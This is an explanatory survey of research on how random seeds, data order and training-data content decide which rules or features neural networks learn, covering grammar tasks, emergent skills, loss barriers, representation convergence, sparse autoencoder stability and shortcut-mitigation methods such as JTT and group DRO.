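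McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, had already seen large differences between seeds on this task. They trained 100 copies of each type of recurrent network they studied. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. For one type, the share of test questions that began with the correct auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across the copies. They were studying how architecture affects the choice of rule, so they reported medians and left the variation between seeds for later work.

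### How the training data sets the odds

The network was also trained on a second task, repeating a statement. Copying does not involve moving an auxiliary, so these statements could be centre-embedded, with a clause in the middle, without revealing the right rule for questions. Sentences with extra clauses at the end, like the one about the waiting dogs, are called right-branching.

When the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule, whether they trained on questions alone or with right-branching statements added. If each run had even a 6% chance of learning the rule, all 50 would fail less than 5% of the time. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

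Qin and colleagues attribute this to the networks' training task, which is predicting the next word. In a right-branching sentence, the verb comes soon after its subject, so the last word or two are usually enough to predict the verb's form. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the subject across a whole clause that has its own verb. Representing the sentence's structure is an efficient way to do that, and the same representation also helps with questions.

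They next mixed the two kinds of statement in different proportions, always with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements.

| Statements to copy | Accuracy on questions where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Usually close to 100% |
| 90% centre-embedded, 10% right-branching | Stable runs split between about 100% and about 0% |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | Consistently 0% |
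| All right-branching | About 25%, which fits neither rule |

As the last row shows, a network that fails to learn the hierarchical rule does not always learn the linear one. Qin and colleagues trace this to a lack of variety in the training data. With few sentence structures, a network can memorise how to handle each one without learning a general rule.

One experiment varied the number of different structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 50 or more, they reliably applied it to everything. Between about five and 20, runs became unstable and results varied from seed to seed.

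The content of the data therefore determines how likely a network is to learn each rule. At the extremes, one rule is almost certain and the seed hardly matters, but in the mixed range the seed determines which rule a network follows. The same pattern appeared in a second task, changing a verb from past to present tense, where a network could make the verb agree with either the subject or the nearest noun.

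### Runs that do not settle on a rule

Many runs on mixed data never settled on either rule. Qin and colleagues measured this by testing each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in accuracy from one test to the next:

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big|A_t-A_{t-1}\big|$$

Here $A_t$ is the accuracy at test $t$ on questions where the rules disagree, and $|T|$ is the number of tests. A run that stays at 100% has a total variation (TV) of 0, and one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6.

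In all five mixtures tested, the runs with stable accuracy ended near 100% or near 0%. In runs that ended in between, accuracy had usually been swinging back and forth. Some swung until the end of training, although the learning rate was falling the whole time. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect throughout.

This limits what the result shows about seeds. The seed determines which rule a stable run learns, but an unstable run's final accuracy also depends on when training stops, and the same network might have looked much more or much less hierarchical a few thousand steps earlier.

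The differences between seeds also appeared late. On the original version of the dataset, every run first fitted the training data and fell to 0% accuracy on the questions where the rules disagree, so every network had learned the linear rule, which is the shortcut. Some networks then moved towards the hierarchical rule, the core feature, but only after the training loss had levelled off. Chance affected whether and when this happened.

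*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many training steps. When centre-embedded sentences made up 10% of the statements, the networks' scores split between 0% and about 80–100%. Networks were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule when this share was higher, but a few followed the linear rule even when all the statements were centre-embedded. The researchers suggest this training set may have lacked variety.

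When 90% of the statements were centre-embedded, networks with three layers clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most networks with six layers reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. The larger networks each applied one rule more consistently, which made the differences between seeds more extreme.

### Initial weights or the order of examples

The seeds in the question-formation experiments changed both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Other researchers have tried to vary only one of them.

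*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) came close to varying only the data order between runs. Every run began from the same weights, pretrained on a large collection of images and captions. The researchers then trained the networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same or different. They used one kind of object for training, such as squiggly outlines, and other kinds for testing, such as photographs of everyday things.

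Across five runs, a vision transformer trained on squiggles had a median accuracy of 97% to 99% on each of the three other kinds of object, but one run did much worse on all three. Two of five runs of a ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters also did much worse. Tartaglini and colleagues note that only the sorting of examples into batches was random, and conclude that the order of the examples determined whether a network found a solution that generalised.

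Their evidence for this is thin. One bad run in five is compatible with a true rate of bad runs anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Only two of the eight combinations of network and training set showed a gap between seeds on all three kinds of unfamiliar object. Each network also received a new final layer, whose initial weights would be a second source of randomness unless they were also fixed. Like LeDoux's experiment with modular addition, theirs does not separate the effect of batch order from the effect of which examples are batched together.

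In a larger experiment, reported in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied both sources separately. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could do this by counting whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses, or by checking the nesting, which requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The string "(())" passes both checks, while "())(" passes only the count. Every training string passed both checks or failed both, and all the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind.

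Li and colleagues used 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay. For each combination, they crossed five sets of initial weights with three data orders, which gave 15 runs. This let them vary the initial weights while keeping the data order fixed, and vary the order while keeping the initial weights fixed. For a fair comparison, they used three sets of initial weights to match the three orders. They then measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy on unfamiliar strings in each group of three runs.

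Runs that differed only in their initial weights showed gaps similar to those between runs that differed only in data order. Many of the gaps were at least 10 percentage points, and the largest exceeded 90. Changing either the initial weights or the data order is therefore enough to change the rule that a network follows.

If a network is close to a tipping point between two rules, any small change may send it to one or the other. Changing the initial weights and changing the data order would then produce equally wide gaps between runs, even though neither pushes the network towards a particular rule. Equal gaps therefore don't show that each source is responsible for half of the outcome.

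The network settings mattered more than either source of chance. None of the 90 networks with one layer learned to check nesting. All of those trained with weight decay learned to count. Of the 30 trained without it, 18 judged unfamiliar strings by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. This third rule gives the wrong answer for many ordinary strings, so the networks must have used something else on those. Two-layer networks tended to check nesting, and three-layer networks varied the most. As with the grammar task, the training recipe limited the possible outcomes, and which of them occurred depended on chance.

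Li and colleagues could also often identify a network's rule without testing it on unfamiliar strings, by examining its attention, the numbers that determine how much each earlier symbol contributes to a later computation. In some networks, attention separated the positions that broke the nesting rule from those that did not, even on ordinary strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with this pattern, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The pattern was missing in about a third of the networks that followed the rule. Finding it also required knowing beforehand which rules were possible, and researchers rarely know that for a network trained on photographs or ordinary text.

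### Skills that only some runs acquire

Chance can also determine whether a language model acquires a skill at all. Zhao and colleagues studied this with MMLU, a large set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would take a lot of compute, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

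| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or higher |

Guessing gives a score of 25%, so a model near 0% must have failed to answer with one of the four options. In the 10% mixture, chance mainly determined whether a model learned the test's format. Users would notice this difference, though it is less interesting than one in knowledge or reasoning.

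The split also appeared in the models' loss on the MMLU questions, which changes smoothly with the probability of the right answer, so it was not just a side effect of counting answers as right or wrong. A statistical test rejected a single group ($p<0.001$). The training loss, however, formed one smooth cluster across the 80 runs and did not reveal that they differed in this skill.

A larger model with 1.5 billion weights scored near or above chance in every run on the 10% mixture. Its runs split into groups only when MMLU questions made up a smaller share of the mixture. Part of this advantage may come from longer training, since the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one twice.

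These results could explain why skills sometimes seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In a hypothetical example, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 45% | 43.3% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |

The average rises gradually, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size is likely to see such a jump, and may conclude that the skill requires a large model.

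Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. They trained 200 networks of each size. As size increased, the most common accuracy jumped, but the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. Size also set a firm lower limit, since networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were. Above that limit, increasing the size mainly improved the chance of success.

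Chance can also affect when a model acquires a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They used ten runs for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to predict the next number, 9.

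Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Ten successes do not prove that every run of a given size would learn it. If each run had a one in four chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about 6% of the time.

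The skill appeared abruptly within each run, when the model acquired suitable attention patterns. One such pattern focuses on the previous symbol, and another on the place in the earlier sequence that the model needs to copy. To test whether the model had lacked only these patterns, Baherwani and colleagues took them from the first saved copy of a model that succeeded and inserted them into the last copy that failed. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 of the model's attention units restored most of the improvement. The rest of the model had evidently been almost ready for some time, and the runs differed in when the patterns formed.

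This suggests a way to reduce the role of chance. In a separate experiment, small transformers had to compute each output from a few specific inputs, and the order and timing in which they learned the outputs varied with the seed. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. They could do this only because they had designed the task and knew which inputs mattered.

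Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the initial weights, but the Pythia runs do not support such a specific conclusion. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the source of most of these runs, changed the data along with the initial weights. Its software shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting them into fixed-length sequences, so two runs differ in the sequences themselves as well as in their order. Zhao and colleagues likewise name both initialisation and data order as influences on which skills a model acquires.

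Most of what these models learned did not depend much on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds at each model size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were models with 410 million weights, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. This is compatible with what Baherwani and colleagues found, because an average over many questions can be similar across seeds even if the runs learn individual skills at different times. Runs with similar averages may also differ in their answers to individual questions.

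### What a single weight can change

The experiments with seeds compare runs that differ completely in their initial weights, their data order or both. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked how small a difference could change where training ends. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, paused at a chosen step, and made a copy of the network with slightly altered weights. They trained the original and the copy to the end on the same minibatches, in the same order and with the same random alterations to the images. The computations were fully repeatable, so two unaltered copies ended up identical, and any final difference must come from the altered weights.

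They compared the two final networks by their loss barrier. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the final weights, then $\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'$ is a blend of the two, and varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 traces a straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which the training loss $L$ along this line exceeds what the two ends would lead one to expect:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

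If the barrier is close to zero, both networks lie in the same low-loss region, and if it is high, a ridge separates them.

At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to produce a high barrier. After about 125 of the 25,000 steps (0.5%), the same changes produced much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still had an effect.

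Larger batches, a wider network with fewer layers, and a longer warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually) each reduced this early sensitivity. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but the barriers at the start remained. Using Adam or weight decay increased the sensitivity.

Networks that had already been trained on other data were far more stable, but more of this pretraining did not always add stability. In some tests with the language models BERT and OLMo, the versions pretrained longest were more sensitive to small changes during later training than versions pretrained less. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the models had fitted their original data too closely.

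The experiment also helps explain why Li and colleagues found initial weights and data order equally influential. If changing one weight can redirect a run, so can almost any other early difference, including a different first minibatch, and it makes little sense to ask which source is mainly responsible. This is an inference across two very different tasks, though, and Kwok and colleagues did not measure which rule or feature their networks used.

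### Why different weights need not mean different features

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute exactly the same function. Take a small network with two ReLU units, each with an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $a$:

$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

With $w_1=a_1=1$ and $w_2=a_2=-1$, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second negative ones, and the network returns $f(x)=x$. Swapping the two units gives $w_1=a_1=-1$ and $w_2=a_2=1$, which computes the same function. Halfway between the two settings, every weight is zero and the network returns 0 for every input. If the target is $x$, both networks fit it exactly, but the barrier between them is high.

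Kwok and colleagues tested whether such swaps explained their barriers. They reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and the barrier did not fall. A better matching method might have lowered it, but they think this is unlikely because the two networks began as near-identical copies. The networks' internal activity also differed more when the alteration was earlier or larger. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions.

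Networks that differ in their loss and internal activity may still use the same features. For example, two networks can both recognise birds by the background but disagree about a photograph of a muddy shore. All the ResNets that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached between 88% and 90% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but the researchers did not test them on pictures in which a shortcut and a core feature conflict.

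In tests on such conflicting examples, networks with different weights often relied on the same feature. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained from ten random starts presumably ended in different regions of weight space, yet all relied on colour. In the grammar task, networks trained with 50 different seeds all learned the linear rule first.

Models in different regions sometimes follow different rules. Qin and colleagues cite a finding by Juneja and colleagues that fine-tuned text classifiers form clusters that follow different heuristics. Kwok and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that barriers separate such models.

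The timing also suggests that the two effects are distinct. The networks that Kwok and colleagues studied became much less sensitive within the first 0.5% of training, whereas networks trained with different seeds on the grammar task began to follow different rules only after the training loss had levelled off. An early random difference might still determine which networks later abandon the linear rule. Repeating the one-weight experiment on the grammar task and checking which rule each copy follows at the end would show whether it does.

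## What repeated training runs have in common

On the grammar task, networks trained with different seeds could learn opposite rules. Repeated runs on the standard image and text datasets have much more in common, though how much depends on whether researchers compare accuracy, answers to individual examples, internal activity or behaviour on unfamiliar data.

### Lucky seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the networks classified 94.42% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly on average, and the best and worst networks were 1.4 percentage points apart. To test whether the best networks were really better, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half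 were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

Networks can score differently on a test set without differing in quality. Suppose every network gets 80 of 100 test pictures right and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 20. Average accuracy is 90%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points between networks. On a million pictures of the same kind, the standard deviation is 0.02 points, so the differences came from the test set being small. Suppose instead that the 20 hard pictures all depend on one feature, which half of the networks have learned. Those networks score 100% and the others 80%, and a larger test set does not shrink the gap.

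The two cases differ in whether errors on different pictures go together. Jordan proves that the variance of the error rate on the underlying distribution equals the average covariance, across runs, between the errors on two randomly drawn examples. To estimate it from a test set of $n$ examples, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\Big(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\Big)$$

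Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong. For the 64-epoch networks, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149, so very little of the variation comes from real differences between the networks.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated standard deviation on the distribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
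| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The last two rows come from fine-tuning two sizes of the pretrained language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Training BERT-Base many times and keeping the run with the best validation score gains almost nothing. The top 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. The same strategy works with BERT-Large because its runs really differ in quality. Jordan attributes these differences to unstable training, and cites earlier work suggesting that raising the learning rate gradually at the start, or training longer at a lower rate, can reduce the instability.

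The training recipe also affected how much the CIFAR-10 networks differed. Doubling the learning rate from its best value of 0.5 raised the estimated variance on the distribution about fivefold. Networks trained without random alterations to the pictures varied 3.5 times as much on the test set as networks trained with the alterations on only a fifth of the data, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

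Networks with equal accuracy can still give different answers. After 128 epochs, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Two networks that differed only in one initial weight, which Jordan had multiplied by 1.001, disagreed on 5.14%. Kwok and colleagues measured the same early sensitivity with loss barriers, but here it barely changed the networks' overall quality.

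These results make it unlikely that the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks differed in any feature that affects many ordinary test pictures, because errors on those pictures would then have tended to occur in the same runs. The results cannot be used to tell whether the networks relied on different features that give the same answers on ordinary pictures, as location and shape do in the stars and moons task.

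### The same examples in the same order

Repeated runs also resemble one another during training. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different initial weights and minibatches. After each epoch, they recorded the share of the copies that classified each picture correctly. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, whereas a typical share would have been close to the average accuracy if the networks had learned independently. So at any given time, nearly all the networks had learned the same pictures.

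Averaging a picture's share over all epochs gives a score for how early networks learn it. These scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of 13 ResNet-50s, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet (another image network), and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Groups trained on different random parts of a dataset also learned a common test set in nearly the same order. Averages over many networks exaggerate how closely single networks agree, but the shares near 0 and 1 show that single networks also agreed closely.

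This is compatible with the independent errors Jordan found. Some pictures are easy for nearly every network, and others are hard for nearly every network. Once those shared difficulties are accounted for, a network's error on one picture is almost no help in predicting whether it will get another one wrong.

The shared order depends on both the data and the network. It disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues gave the small photographs random labels, and when they trained networks on artificial images of striped patches. Neural networks did share an order on every real dataset the researchers tested. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a different order from neural networks; the correlation between the two orders was only 0.35.

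Two networks can learn the same examples at the same point in training while using different features. For example, both could learn an early batch of bird photographs, one from the birds and the other from the water behind them.

*Grokking vs. Learning: Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) looked at features more directly. It compared grokking with steady learning on three tasks, two of which it describes in full, and switched between the two routes by multiplying the initial weights by a constant. In one task, networks had to tell ordered from disordered patterns on a 16×16 grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. A network can do this using the magnetisation, which is the surplus of magnets pointing one way, or the energy, which depends on how many neighbours point in opposite directions. By either route, every neuron in the final layer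 followed the energy almost perfectly.

The researchers had arranged the data to favour that result by including ordered patterns with unusually low magnetisation, which a network relying on magnetisation would misclassify. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the content of the data can determine which feature a network learns, whatever path training takes, but it doesn't show what happens when two features fit the data equally well.

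On modular addition, both routes produced neurons that each specialised in a single frequency. The researchers measured how concentrated a neuron's weights were on one frequency, regardless of which frequency it was. In LeDoux's experiment, the order of the examples determined the strongest frequency. Networks can therefore learn the same kind of feature, here a frequency, but differ in which one they use.

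### Language models across seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models assign to the next token. They used five runs at each of five sizes from the PolyPythias collection, and 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' distributions $p$ and $q$, averaged over contexts and pairs of seeds:

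$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The measured difference between two models is zero when they give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The difference between models trained with different seeds went through four phases.

| Training steps | What the models learn | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; every token has about the same probability | Nearly constant |
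| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | To use the context | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | To make better use of the context | Falls slowly in larger models, barely changes in the smallest |

Predictions improved throughout, even while the models grew apart. Suppose a sentence has two possible continuations with true probabilities of 80% and 20%. Two models both start at 50/50, where each has a divergence of 0.19 from the truth. If one moves to 90/10 and the other to 65/35, they end up on opposite sides of the true probabilities. Their divergences from the truth fall to 0.04 and 0.05, but the divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.17.

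The example also suggests why larger models reconverge. Models that matched the true distribution exactly would make the same predictions, and a larger model can get closer to that distribution. A small model has to leave out some patterns, and models trained from different seeds may leave out different ones. Fehlauer and colleagues propose that a model needs a certain size to learn a stable distribution, but they do not test why. They also observe that models trained from different seeds begin to reconverge around the time they form induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. These units may stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide.

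Even models that reconverged agreed more on some tokens than on others. Different seeds gave similar predictions for common tokens and for function words such as "the", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, which have little effect on an average over ordinary text, they ended up further apart than before training.

There is some evidence that the internal organisation of language models is also similar across seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with three million weights four times, changing the initial weights and the order of minibatches each time. They measured how changes to each attention unit affect the prediction of each token, then drew maps that put tokens with similar measurements close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as numbers or word endings, tended to occupy the same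 regions on all four maps. The researchers judged this by eye, and the maps differed somewhat.

### Whether representations converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, covering models that differ in architecture, data and even kind of input. They argue that image models and language models represent the distances between inputs in increasingly similar ways as they grow, and propose that all these representations are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

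One way to test this is to feed pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's internal activity. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would score about 1% (10 in 1,023). Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, not just close neighbours.

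Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. The CKA of two unrelated representations rises with the number of units relative to the number of test items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and recomputed the best match each time. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the level that shuffled data exceeds only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

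$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big)$$

Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models therefore place more of the same items close together, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), Huh and colleagues had themselves seen only a very weak trend with CKA.

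You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of links, then counts the links that the two representations share. After calibration, this measure also rose with model capability. When they also required the distances to match, the trend flattened for both local and global measures. Models thus seem to converge on which items belong together, locally and globally, much more than on how far apart the items are.

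Measurement errors can also hide similarity. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that noise in the observations lowers the measured alignment between image and language models, and that most studies do not correct for it.

Better measurements would not settle what the models have converged on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not establish that models represent the same thing, and warns against mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. Different models can converge because they have learned the same shortcut from similar data. For example, two networks that both classify Waterbirds photographs by background could agree closely about which photographs have similar representations.

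### Different dictionaries for one network

One result appears to be evidence against this. Researchers often look for a language model's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the model's internal activity. The SAE approximates each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers interpret each direction as a feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the SAEs' initial weights. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 directions each had only 42% of them in common. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 directions, the figure was 30%. Many of the unshared directions had a clear interpretation, so a researcher who trained a single SAE would have missed some meaningful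 features.

This variation comes from the SAEs themselves. All the SAEs for a given model were applied to the same finished network, whose features were fixed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a definitive list of its features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 to see which directions vary. About half of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth reappeared in no more than 5%. The unstable directions were active less often and mostly responded to details of spelling or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstructed activity and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable directions.

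Taken together, the unstable directions from each seed also covered much the same region of the space of possible activity, but different SAEs divided that region up differently, just as people can describe positions on a flat map with many different pairs of axes. To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but the directions for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this can cause instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable direction in a real model.

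SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights produced few stable directions, so stability reflects something the model acquired in training. Automatically generated descriptions were a poorer guide to what the model had learned, because they could look convincing even for the random model.

Whether an SAE's directions reappear across training runs depends heavily on how the SAE is set up. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost no stable directions when each SAE could use 256 at a time, however long it trained. With 64 at a time, statistics from a single SAE predicted which directions would reappear, with an AUC of 0.869. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that stability between runs is a precondition for recovering a model's true features. Without that stability, comparing two language models through one SAE each would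 mix differences between the models with differences between the SAEs.

### Similar representations, different answers

Two networks can have nearly identical representations by these measures and still follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs. The formula for linear CKA shows how. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the activity of two networks on the same inputs, with each unit's average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

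where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The entries are proportional to covariances, which already grow with the square of the activity, so a feature with three times the activity of another counts 81 times as much.

For example, a simplified version of the grammar task might use only the auxiliaries "does" and "doesn't", and two networks might each have a layer with two units. The first unit is +3 or −3 depending on whether the main verb has an object, and both networks represent this in the same way. The second unit is +1 for "does" and −1 for "doesn't", and determines the first word of the question. It follows the main clause's auxiliary in one network and the first auxiliary in the sentence in the other. If all these properties are balanced and the presence of an object is unrelated to the auxiliaries, the scores are as follows.

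| Test sentences in which the two auxiliaries differ | Linear CKA | Questions that begin with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.9995 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 50% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

Even when the networks disagree on half of the sentences, their similarity is almost perfect, because the shared feature accounts for most of the activity. In the last row, they disagree on every sentence and the score is exactly 1. The weaker unit in one network is always the negative of its counterpart, so the distances between sentences are the same in both networks. Neighbour overlap would also be perfect.

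The second row is closest to ordinary test data, where inputs on which two rules give different answers are rare. These inputs barely affect average accuracy, divergence or similarity, and if they are equally rare in training, they also have little influence on which rule the network learns. Repeated runs can then match on almost everything researchers usually measure but differ on these inputs.

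Jordan's experiments on ImageNet fit this pattern. The table shows the estimated differences in accuracy among 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their seeds.

| Test pictures | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings and positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic versions of the objects | 0.181 |
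| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The further the pictures departed from the training data, the more accuracy tended to vary with the seed. Networks that did well on the drawings also tended to do slightly better on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like pictures, but no better on ObjectNet. This suggests that the runs differed in particular features rather than in general quality, though Jordan did not identify them.

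Even on drawings, most of these networks had accuracies within half a point of one another, whereas accuracy on the grammar task could range from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. A likely reason is that the training data for the grammar task contained no questions for which the two rules gave different answers, while a dataset as varied as ImageNet probably includes many photographs on which any given shortcut fails.

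## How far practitioners can choose the features

Practitioners can weaken a shortcut directly by making photographs on which it fails count for more in training. Other methods change which learned features a network uses, combine the features of several runs, or alter the instructions that accompany the data. Most of these methods work only if someone already knows the shortcut, and that requirement seems to limit control more than randomness does.

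### Giving the exceptions more weight

Waterbirds contains four groups of pictures, since either type of bird can appear on land or on water. The shortcut fails in the two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If someone has labelled the background of every training picture, a practitioner can repeat the pictures in the small groups until the background no longer predicts the bird. Another option is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group is worst:

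$$\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$.

If the exceptions make up a share $\lambda$ of the data and extra copies make each count $u$ times, their share of the total weight is $u\lambda/(u\lambda+1-\lambda)$. Counting each exception 11 times raises their share from 1% to 10%.

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice* (JTT), use a network's mistakes to find the exceptions. JTT trains an ordinary network for a limited time, then trains a second network on the same data with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. This works only if the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification, and their theorem provides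 one for the XOR task. At the stage of training the theorem describes, the network's mistakes would almost exactly match the exceptions.

The table gives each method's accuracy on the group it handled worst. JTT used no group labels in training, while group DRO used them for every example.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
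| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
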